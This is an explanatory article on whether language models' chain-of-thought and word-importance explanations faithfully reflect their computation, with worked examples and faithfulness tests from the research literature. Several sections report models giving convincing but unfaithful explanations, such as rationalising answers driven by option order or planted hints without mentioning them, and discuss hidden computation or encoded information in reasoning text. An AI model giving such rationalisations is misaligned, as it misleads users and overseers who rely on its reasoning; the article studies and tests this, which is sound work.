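# Chain-of-thought and token-importance explanations from language models: what each reveals and whether it is faithful

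## What are the two kinds of explanation, and what would make one faithful?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain their own answers, commonly in one of two formats. In one, the model writes out its reasoning step by step. In the other, it lists or scores the words of the question that mattered most for the answer. Both are called self-explanations because the model that gave the answer also writes the explanation. Researchers disagree about how much either format reveals about the computation behind the answer. Part of the difficulty is that the model generates a self-explanation in the same way as it generates any other text.

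### How a model writes an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Each token the model writes therefore becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

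A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same reply each time. Higher temperatures even out the probabilities, so less likely tokens come up more often. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "my favorite food is" and a request for the important words. At temperature 0 the reply is "pizza" every time, and as the temperature rises "noodles", "pasta" and "dumpling" also appear. Explanations therefore vary from run to run, as answers do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that nobody should treat the explanation from a single run as definitive evidence about a model.

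### Steps and word lists

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes, usually before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write such steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. They mainly wanted to improve the models' answers, especially to mathematical word problems. They also suggested that the steps give some insight into how the model might have reached its answer, but they left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question. Chains of thought have since become routine because developers train reasoning models to write a long one before answering.

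In a token-importance explanation, the model lists or scores the input words that mattered most for its answer. Tanneru and colleagues compare this format with chain of thought and illustrate both with one question: Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven, Jake has 17 peaches, how many does Steven have? For a chain of thought, they prompt the model for numbered steps, each with a confidence. The sample reply restates the two facts, adds 17 and 11, and gives 28, with 100% confidence at every step. For token importance, they prompt the model to score each word, with the scores adding up to 100. That sample reply gives 20 to "Jake", 20 to "Steven" and 60 to "peaches", followed by the same answer, 28.

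One reason to ask a model for these explanations is that the alternatives need access that outsiders often lack. Many established explanation methods use a model's gradients (how its output shifts under tiny changes to the input) or its token probabilities. Tanneru and colleagues pointed out that closed commercial models exposed neither, and access has improved only a little since. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) notes that commercial interfaces that return token probabilities often limit them to the 20 most likely tokens or fewer. In *System1-Arena* (2026), a comparison of models as classifiers, the closed models had to write their probabilities as numbers in the reply.

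Self-explanations are also easier to obtain, since they take one extra sentence in the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that the older methods scale badly to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that tracing a model's internal mechanisms takes expertise most users do not have. However, users do not always see the written reasoning in full. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed providers and found that in March 2026 DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed users the raw text, while Anthropic's user interface showed a summary.

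### Before or after the answer

An explanation can come before the answer or after it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as probabilities. With x for the question, e for the explanation and y for the answer, they are:

- explain-then-answer: the model draws e from p(e | x), then y from p(y | x, e)
- answer-then-explain: the model draws y from p(y | x), then e from p(e | x, y)

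The bar means "given". In the first order, the answer depends partly on the explanation, while in the second the explanation depends on the answer instead.

This follows from token-by-token generation. When a model has written "17 + 11" about the peaches, those tokens are in its context as it produces the answer, so it has only one addition left to do. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes written steps as a kind of external memory from which the model can fetch intermediate results. It adds that a chain of thought could also help because each extra token, whatever it is, gives the model another pass through all its layers.

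Wei and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. When the models wrote only a row of dots as long as the equation they needed before answering, they did about as well as with no reasoning at all. They did no better when the reasoning came after the answer. For those models, the content of the steps seems to have improved the answers, and only when the steps came first. The result may not generalize, since *Opening the Black Box* also cites later experiments in which models solved hard reasoning tasks while writing nothing but dots. Where that happens, the extra computation matters, and a reader may learn little about it from the written words.

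A word list written after the answer cannot affect that answer, because the model does not go back to change tokens it has already written. Ye and Durrett (2022) make the same point about free-text explanations in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They add that worked explanations in the prompt still influence the answer, because the prompt comes before it.

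When a model scores words before answering, the words and scores become part of the input from which it computes the answer, as a chain of thought written first does. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative at temperature 0. It was right on 85% when it scored every word first, 88% when it scored the words afterwards, and 92% when it gave no word scores. These gaps of three and four reviews are weak evidence of any effect. If the drop from 92% to 88% is real, however, the request for scores must have caused it by changing the prompt, because the scores themselves came after the answer. Huang and colleagues accordingly treat the same model under two different prompts as two different models. An explanation obtained under one prompt may not describe the answer that the model would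 have given under another.

More recent work suggests that the effect of order depends on what one measures. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that moving the explanation can significantly change the answers of models that handle both images and text. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), however, models chose largely the same passages as evidence in either order, with an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical selections.

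A reasoning model's hidden chain of thought may already contain an answer before the visible reply begins. Even a word list at the top of the reply could then be post hoc, meaning that it explains an answer that was already settled. More generally, an explanation that comes before the answer can influence it but doesn't necessarily do so.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated, though an explanation can have either without the other. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

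Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an example of an explanation that is plausible and unfaithful. A model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" made sense, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. It chose B, and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could certainly take one. When the experimenters swapped the two labels, the model chose B again, which now meant the opposite. This time it explained that throws usually fall to goalkeepers or defenders and not to midfielders like Silva. A reader who saw only one of these replies might well accept it. But the only thing that had changed was the order of the options, and neither explanation mentions it. (A single pair of replies could also differ through random sampling, which is why serious tests use many.)

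*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the opposite case. It examined a conventional text classifier, not a language model, that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The paper's explanation method picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as the words behind one of the classifier's predictions. These words are an absurd basis for recognising a message about atheism, but the classifier does appear to have relied on them. "Posting", a word from the message headers, occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the same pages.

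Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the first of these two failures. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the program reached that prediction. The judge would probably have been better off with an explanation that looked wrong. Language models seem especially prone to giving convincing but unfaithful explanations. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plausibility of the models' explanations to training on a wide range of human writing and then on human feedback, neither of which checks an explanation against the computation it describes.

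People therefore cannot establish faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, but no highlight would accurately show how the model reached its answer. Tests of faithfulness have to examine the model's behaviour or internals instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails.

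Faithfulness means somewhat different things for the two formats. A word list is faithful to the extent that the words it ranks highly affected the answer more than the others did. A chain of thought must meet more conditions. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that each step matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, and that the text omit no critical cause, though it need not describe every internal operation. They add a fourth condition, that the reasoning be sound, but say it is not strict. This condition fits poorly with the others, because a model that reasons badly and accurately reports that reasoning has given a faithful explanation on Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

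### The older way to find important words

Researchers were scoring the importance of words long before they could ask a model to do it. External attribution means importance scores that an outside method computes without using the model's own report. The simplest method is occlusion, which deletes a word and measures how much the model's score for its answer changes.

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

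Here x is the input, w is the word, and f is the model's score for the answer it gave. To use invented numbers, suppose a model gives "negative" a score of 0.9 for the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", and 0.3 without "boring". Then "boring" has an importance of 0.6. Importance is negative when deleting a word raises the score. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used a similar formula that tracks the score of the correct label. One review called a film flat except for one revelatory performance, and they found that their model did better on it when "revelatory" was deleted.

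Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it can miss words that work together. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", deleting either word may not change the score. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, deletes many random sets of words and records the model's score each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from the words present, and each word's weight is its importance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP measures how much the expected score changes when each word is added to the words already known, and averages this over every order in which the words could be added.

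All three methods need only the model's outputs, so in principle they work on closed models, but they are slow and the scores they rely on may be poor. The standard LIME software makes 5,000 queries to explain one prediction. Huang and colleagues cut this to an average of 183, but each explanation still took about 20 minutes. They also had no access to ChatGPT's token probabilities, so for f they used the confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote in its reply. Their occlusion and LIME scores therefore depend indirectly on the model's own report of its confidence.

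These methods also don't provide a correct answer for judging a model's own word list. Jacovi and Goldberg describe any map of important words as a claim about the model that needs testing and that usually assumes each word contributes independently. If a model's list disagrees with LIME's, either could be wrong.

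## What can a list of words and a list of steps each say about a computation?

Even a perfectly accurate explanation is limited by its format, and a word list can convey different information from a chain of thought. Tanneru and colleagues illustrate both with a problem about peaches that is small enough to check by hand.

### The peaches problem in both formats

Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven, and Jake has 17. How many does Steven have? Each prompt asks for an answer, an explanation and a confidence level in a single reply.

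| | Word list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Score each word from 0 to 100 for its importance to the answer | Answer step by step, with a confidence for each step |
| Extra rule | The scores must add up to 100 | None |
| Overall confidence refers to | Whether the scores are correct | Whether the reasoning is correct |
| Explanation in the printed reply | Jake 20, Steven 20, peaches 60 | 1. Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven (100%). 2. Jake has 17 peaches (100%). 3. So Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 (100%). |
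| Answer and overall confidence | 28, 100% | 28, 100% |

Tanneru and colleagues print these replies in their prompt templates without naming a model that wrote them, so the replies are best read as examples of the formats rather than as results. The 100% confidence is realistic, though, because the confidence levels models gave in the study's experiments were usually nearly as high.

The question's original wording has 18 words, 13 of them distinct, but the word-list reply scores only three. Those three scores add up to 100, so every other word, including "11", "17" and "fewer", effectively gets zero.

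### Checking the word list by hand

A reader can check these scores by editing the question and working out the new answer.

| Edit | Correct answer | Score of the edited word |
|---|---|---|
| "peaches" becomes "apples" throughout | 28 | 60 |
| "Steven" becomes "Maria" throughout | 28 | 20 |
| "17" becomes "18" | 29 | none |
| "11" becomes "12" | 29 | none |
| "fewer" becomes "more" | 6 | none |

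The highest-scoring word can change without affecting the answer, and the list omits all three words that determine the arithmetic.

The names are harder to score than the table suggests. If only the last "Steven" is changed to "Jake", the question becomes how many peaches Jake has, and the answer is 17. If only the last "peaches" is changed to "apples", the question has no answer. These words link the sentences, so changing one occurrence can affect the answer even though renaming the person or the fruit throughout does not. A single score for "Steven" cannot reflect the difference between its two occurrences. On a generous reading, then, the three listed words have some bearing on the answer, but a score of zero for "17" is still indefensible as an account of correct arithmetic.

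So far this describes what a correct solver depends on, but a particular model may depend on something else. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) built a solver that deliberately had no information about word order, and looked at its attention weights, which show how heavily it drew on each word. One problem said that John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses. The solver put all its weight on the word "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem instead gave a total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the solver still relied on "every" and multiplied again, giving 72.

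A faithful word list for that solver would put "every" at the top, even if that looked odd to a reader. More capable solvers of the time also took shortcuts. The best of them still solved 64.4% of the problems in one standard collection and 77.7% in another after the question was deleted from each problem. These were small networks trained for the task, so we can infer little from them about current language models, but they show that a right answer is poor evidence about which words produced it.

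The peaches list could even be faithful if the model had memorised this problem and its answer during training, and recognised it by the combination of Jake, Steven and peaches. Those three words would then be the ones that mattered, and the model might still answer 28 after someone changed 17 to 18. Testing this would require running the edited questions through the model.

### What perfect word scores leave out

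Suppose now that someone had the exact importance of every word, in the form of Shapley values, the order-averaged scores behind SHAP. With two inputs, A and B, there are only two orders in which they can arrive:

Shapley value of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)]

Here v is the model's score for its answer when the model has only the inputs in the brackets. The table applies this to three simple rules a model might follow.

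| Rule | v(nothing) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

When both inputs are necessary, adding A first changes nothing and adding it after B raises the score from 0 to 1, so A's average contribution is ½. When either input is enough, A contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, which also averages to ½. When each input adds half, A contributes ½ in either order.

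*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains that Shapley values give interchangeable inputs equal scores, and that the scores always add up to the total change in output. A and B therefore each get a score of ½ under any rule that treats them alike and takes the output from 0 to 1. But the rules differ in what happens when someone deletes A, which a user would care about. The output falls to 0 if both inputs are necessary, stays at 1 if either is enough, and falls to ½ if each adds half.

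The last column does distinguish the rules. It shows the interaction between the inputs, v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing). *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) interprets a positive interaction as inputs that complement each other, a negative one as redundancy, and zero as independence. A list of single words can't show an interaction, because an interaction belongs to a pair of words.

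The same thing happens with the peaches problem. Suppose a model gives the answer 28 a probability of one when it sees "11", "17" and "fewer" together, and zero otherwise. Each of the three words then has a Shapley value of one third. If "more" replaces "fewer", the model subtracts and answers 6, and "11", "17" and "more" get one third each. The scores identify the right words both times, but they don't show that the model added in one case and subtracted in the other.

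Inputs with equal scores can also have unequal effects. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the formula X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, where each input is 1 in the case being explained and averages 0 overall. Shapley values split a joint effect equally among the inputs that produce it, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. X₂ and X₃ therefore each get half of the 2 from their product, and all three inputs score 1. But setting X₂ to 0 lowers the result by 2, twice as much as setting X₁ to 0 does.

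A score of zero can also be misleading. Suppose a rule outputs 1 when exactly one of A and B is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding A raises the output by 1 if B is absent and lowers it by 1 if B is present. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so it is 0 for A, and likewise for B, even though adding or removing either input always changes the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows more generally that exact Shapley values can be zero for inputs that matter to a prediction and non-zero for inputs that don't.

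Double negatives work in roughly this way, because each negative reverses the meaning and the two cancel. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, consider how a sentiment classifier rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, but hiding "never" makes the classifier's output negative. Their method identifies the two words as a pair, and it can search for such groups in inputs of about 1,000 words or passages, where earlier methods could handle about 20. One could also prompt a language model to score pairs, but scoring every word and every pair in the 18-word peaches question would produce 171 numbers, more than most people would want to read.

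*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result about SHAP and similar methods. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it usually is for neural networks, models with identical scores can respond to a change in an input in arbitrarily different ways. Someone who has only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising an input raises the output. The paper cites a clinical-trials study that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival, an inference the theorem undermines.

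Their proof covers inputs that vary continuously, though they say it would extend to inputs with more than a few possible values. It therefore applies more directly to the numbers in a word problem than to whether a word is present. It is also a worst-case result, and most scoring methods do describe simple additive models correctly. They advise deciding what one wants to know about the model and then querying it directly with many altered inputs.

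### When scores must add up to 100

Shapley values also have a fixed total, which is the amount by which all the inputs together moved the model's score. The total in Tanneru and colleagues' prompt is always 100, regardless of how much the words changed the score. If two words raised the score for an answer by 0.6 and 0.3, they get 67 and 33 points. They get the same points if they raised it by only 0.06 and 0.03. A model that answers 28 to every question would still have to assign 100 points to the words.

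Scores between 0 and 100 also can't show that a word counted against the answer. In the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", the word "ok" presumably makes the answer "negative" less likely. Occlusion can give "ok" a score below zero, but a model following this prompt has to give it zero or a positive score, and a positive score would suggest that the word supported the answer.

Shares are also hard to compare between questions. Three indispensable words might get 33 points each, while ten would get 10 each, even though removing any one of them would do just as much damage. Bilodeau and colleagues think a fixed total is part of the problem even for Shapley values, because dividing a total is a different task from predicting what happens when an input changes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly argues that dividing a total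 makes sense for additive models but much less sense for others.

For their experiments on how consistent explanations are, Tanneru and colleagues used a simpler prompt, asking the model only to list the important words in descending order. This avoids the fixed total but forces the model to rank words that may be equally important. If "11", "17" and "fewer" are all indispensable, all six possible orders are equally good. Two replies could list the same three words with none in the same position, and the study's measure would count that as no agreement.

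### What the steps add

The chain of thought for the peaches problem supplies much of what the word list lacks. Its last step contains both numbers, the operation and the result, so anyone can check the sum. Chains for longer problems also include intermediate results. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain gives the third side as 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The number 13 is not in the question, so a list that scores the question's words cannot include it.

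Intermediate results can also reveal that something is missing from the chain. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that wrongly calculates the third side as 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment. A reader can see without access to the model that the 13 cannot have come from the written calculation.

The peaches chain has gaps of its own. It doesn't explain why "fewer" calls for addition, which is the one point where a careless solver would go wrong. Its first two steps only repeat the question and may not affect the answer. One of Barez and colleagues' tests for a step is to replace it with its negation and see whether the answer changes. A chain also doesn't show how much each word mattered. If dozens of words in a film review each shift a verdict slightly, a list of scores would describe this much better than a few sentences of reasoning.

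A step can also name an operation without showing how the model carried it out. Barez and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the process resembled ordinary addition, and part resembled a lookup table for sums such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues treat such cases as incomplete but not false. That seems right for a bare step such as 36 + 59 = 95, which gives no method. It seems too lenient for the model's explanation about carrying, which describes a method but leaves out the lookup table.

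### Two computations behind one chain

Two models could write the peaches chain word for word and still reach the answer differently. One has no answer when it begins, gets 28 by doing the addition in the last step, and copies that result as its final answer. The other works out 28 while processing the question, before writing anything, and then produces steps that lead there. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case chain of thought as computation and the second chain of thought as rationalisation. Because the text is the same in both cases, a reader cannot tell from it which one occurred.

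An experimenter might tell the two models apart by changing the last step to 17 + 11 = 29 and letting each continue. The model that relies on its steps should answer 29, while the model that had already settled on 28 should still answer 28. Real models seem to do some of each. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted steps written by Google's Gemma-2-9B, and the model then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. A model might also use both routes at once. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* cautions that even when altering a step changes the answer, the model may be relying on other computation that it never wrote down.

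A chain written after the decision can still be accurate. The model that settled on 28 early may have done so by adding 17 and 11, and its steps would then correctly describe a computation they played no part in. That chain could be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but Barez and colleagues would reject it because they require the conclusion to depend on the written reasoning. An accurate description may be enough for someone who wants to know how the model got 28, but not for someone who hopes to change the model's answer by correcting its steps.

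### What each format has room for

An answer can depend on facts that are not in the question. Tanneru and colleagues also tested models on StrategyQA, a set of questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require unstated background knowledge. A word list can include "Aristotle" and "laptop", but only a chain of thought can state when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

Other causes of an answer, such as a planted hint or the order of the options, are in the prompt but are not part of any argument for that answer. A word list can include the hint's words if the model scores the whole prompt, but it cannot express an effect of order. A chain of thought can describe either cause, but the format does not require the model to do so.

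| | Word list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, with weights | Yes, if the steps repeat them, but usually without weights |
| Operations | No | Yes, though not necessarily how the model carried them out |
| Intermediate results | No | Yes |
| Interactions | Only with extra scores for pairs or groups | Yes, in words or as a formula |
| Recalled knowledge | No, only the words that may have triggered it | Yes |
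| Unstated influences | Only if they are words that the model scores | Only if the model chooses to mention them |

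## How can faithfulness be tested from outside the model?

A model's chain-of-thought and token-importance explanations can both be inaccurate, so researchers test them by experiment. In most tests, they change the question or the written reasoning, run the model again, and check whether the effect on the answer matches what the explanation implies. These tests need only the model's replies or, in some cases, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

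### Deleting the listed words

If a word list is accurate, deleting the listed words should weaken the answer, and keeping only those words should preserve it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations that highlight words, measures both:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the input, r is the set of listed words, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A faithful list has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near or below zero. (Confusingly, a low sufficiency value means that the words are sufficient.)

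Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the earlier review, "The movie was boring but visually ok". All the numbers here are invented.

| Listed word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boring" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| "movie" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

For a one-word list, comprehensiveness equals the occlusion score. Sufficiency is slightly negative for "boring" because the rest of the review, especially "visually ok", shifted the prediction in the opposite direction.

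Applying these formulas to a ranked list of words requires a cut-off. *ERASER* uses the average number of words that human annotators highlighted in the same dataset. Alternatively, it deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results.

Another measure, the decision flip, needs no probabilities. The experimenter deletes words in ranked order and counts the deletions needed to change the answer, with a lower count being better. If "boring" were ranked first, the answer would change after one deletion, but if it were ranked third, behind two words that hardly matter, the change would take three.

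Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) argue in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that sufficiency measures the influence of the words left out as much as the influence of the words kept. They conclude that sufficiency scores are informative only relative to one another.

Deleting words can also leave unnatural text, such as a review reduced to the word "boring". Kamp and colleagues note that such fragments can make models behave irregularly, so a fall in probability might reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of the deleted words. *ERASER* reports scores for randomly ranked words for comparison, which helps because random deletions also leave fragments.

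### Letting the model answer "unknown"

Chat models add a difficulty of their own, because they often decline to classify a text that lacks the crucial information. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, made use of this reluctance. For film reviews, their check has four steps:

1. The model classifies the review, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers. The experimenters keep only reviews that it classifies correctly.
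2. The model lists the most important words, so chosen that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. A program replaces each listed word with a marker that reads "REDACTED".
4. In a fresh session, the model classifies the redacted review under the same prompt as before.

The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review and answers "unknown". The test uses a fresh session because the model could otherwise respond to the earlier conversation. In a variant, the model redacts the text itself. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts the prompts to step-by-step explanations. The model answers a question from the written steps, edits the steps to support a different answer, and answers again from the edited version.

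The redaction check is lenient because it tests all the listed words together. The peaches list contained "Jake", "Steven" and "peaches". With those words redacted, the text no longer shows who has 17 of anything or whose total the question is about. A careful model should answer "unknown", so the list would pass despite omitting both numbers. A list containing only "17" would also pass. Passing shows that the model could not reach its answer with all the listed words removed, but not that each word mattered or that the list is complete. The check does handle redundancy well. If either "dull" or "tedious" is enough for a negative verdict, the list must include both to pass.

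Madsen and colleagues replaced words with a marker instead of deleting them, to keep the text grammatical. They found similar results whether a program or the model did the redacting, and took this as evidence that the markers cause no problems. This evidence is weak, because the model has to read text containing markers in both cases.

The check also assumes that the model answers from the text in front of it. In a critique of such tests published in July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed. A model might, for example, recognise a film from its cast and remember its reputation. If it used the listed words when they were present and relied on memory only after they were removed, the test would wrongly fail an accurate list. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead count the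 unchanged prediction against the explanation, because the model didn't need the words it had supposedly relied on.

The critique by Herrewijnen and colleagues applies to any test that compares answers before and after an edit. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified three assumptions behind such tests: models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, a model that decides similarly on similar inputs reasons similarly, and the parts of an input contribute independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of these holds for language models. Answers vary between runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. Unnatural text can also make the model refuse to answer, and machine-written text may contain patterns that the model exploits.

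Their conclusion that the existing tests do not suit self-explanations seems too strong, because experimenters can measure some of these effects. Repeated runs without edits show how often answers change by chance, and irrelevant edits of a similar size show how often they change for superficial reasons. Reliance on memory is harder to control for.

### Editing the written steps

Experimenters can edit a chain of thought without changing the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 chains, mostly three to six sentences long, and prompted the model for a final answer after each.

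| Test | Change to the chain | Measurement | Result that favours faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut it off after each sentence in turn | How often the answer matches the one given after the full chain | Few matches |
| Inserted error | Replace one sentence with a mistaken version, then let the model continue | How often the answer matches the original one | Few matches |
| Filler text | Replace the whole chain with dots | Accuracy | No gain over answering without a chain |
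| Paraphrase | Reword the opening sentences, then let the model continue | Accuracy | No loss compared with the original wording |

The truncation test checks for post hoc reasoning. If the model gives the same answer with no steps, one step or all of them, it had probably reached that answer before writing the steps. Lanham and colleagues plot the percentage of answers that match the full-chain answer against the share of the chain that remains, and report the area above the curve. Suppose a four-sentence chain gives 40% matches with no sentences, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as each sentence is added. If straight lines join those points, the area above them is 0.35. If the answers always matched, the area would be 0.

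A match is ambiguous, however. If someone cuts the peaches chain just before "17 + 11 = 28", most models could still do the sum without writing it down, but that doesn't show that they ignored the written sum when it was there. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a related objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, which is that these tests depend on the assumption that the model needs the chain, when it may be able to work from the question alone.

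In the inserted-error test, a second model writes a mistake into the chain of thought. In one multiple-choice example, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two percentages and correctly reached 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model continued to 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the altered step. But Madsen and colleagues point out that a model that keeps its original answer may have read the mistake as a typing error. It might even correct the mistake openly in the next sentence, but the test compares only final answers, so it can't distinguish a correction from a step the model ignored.

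The filler-text test extends Wei and colleagues' experiment with dots. Lanham and colleagues tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest chain of thought sampled for each question. A gain in accuracy from the dots would suggest that the model does computation the text does not reveal. The lack of a gain proves less, because the model might still do unreported work while it writes real sentences.

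The paraphrase test checks for information hidden in the wording of the chain, such as a choice of phrase that affects the model's answer but means nothing to a reader. The model that does the rewording isn't given the question, to keep it from adding the right answer. It rewords only the opening of the chain because the last sentences usually state the answer, and any paraphrase would preserve it.

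All four tests examine whether and how the answer depends on the chain. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call this dependence causal faithfulness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text accurately describes how the model decided. Even a post hoc explanation can be faithful in this second sense. Lanham and colleagues accordingly present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They could not say how much weight each test deserves because they had no independent knowledge of the model's reasoning.

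### Rebuilding the question from the explanation

Sufficiency is easy to test for a word list, because the experimenter can keep the listed words and delete the rest. This doesn't work for free text, so *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) uses a new question built from the reasons that the model gave. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one pair it answered "neither" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The experimenters then gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". This time it answered that the second sentence follows from the first, so the explanation failed the test. The method works only when explanations fit known templates, and it could rebuild fewer than half of the questions of this type.

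In *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath use the model itself to test whether its explanation is sufficient. The model answers a question and explains the answer, then writes other questions that could have the same explanation and answers those. If the explanation is sufficient, the new answers should resemble the original one. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, unless an explanation always goes with the same output, it can be sufficient for one range of questions and insufficient for another. A sufficiency score therefore has to come with a description of the inputs used to compute it.

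### Planting a hint

The planted-hint test checks whether an explanation mentions an influence that the experimenter already knows about. Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2023, which Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate with a multiple-choice question about the value of 3! (3 × 2 × 1), where option A is 3 and option B is 6. Without a hint, the model multiplies the numbers and chooses B. The experimenter then adds that the suggested answer is A. If the model now writes that 3! equals 3 and chooses A without mentioning the suggestion, its explanation is unfaithful. The hint can also be indirect, such as a set of worked examples in which the answer is always A.

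In this test, the experimenter knows at least one real cause of the answer, which is rare in this field. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the hint as an influence, and so should not be expected to report it. That may explain the omission, but the model's explanation still leaves out what changed the answer. The test's narrowness is a bigger limitation. Nguyen and colleagues note that it can detect only the influences that someone thought to plant.

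### Inserting a word

In a more general version, researchers insert an ordinary word into the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. Atanasova and colleagues gave their model a description of a man in a black suit, followed by the sentence "A tall person in a suit". The model answered that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, because not all men are tall. When they added "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction". The new explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it did not mention "blue".

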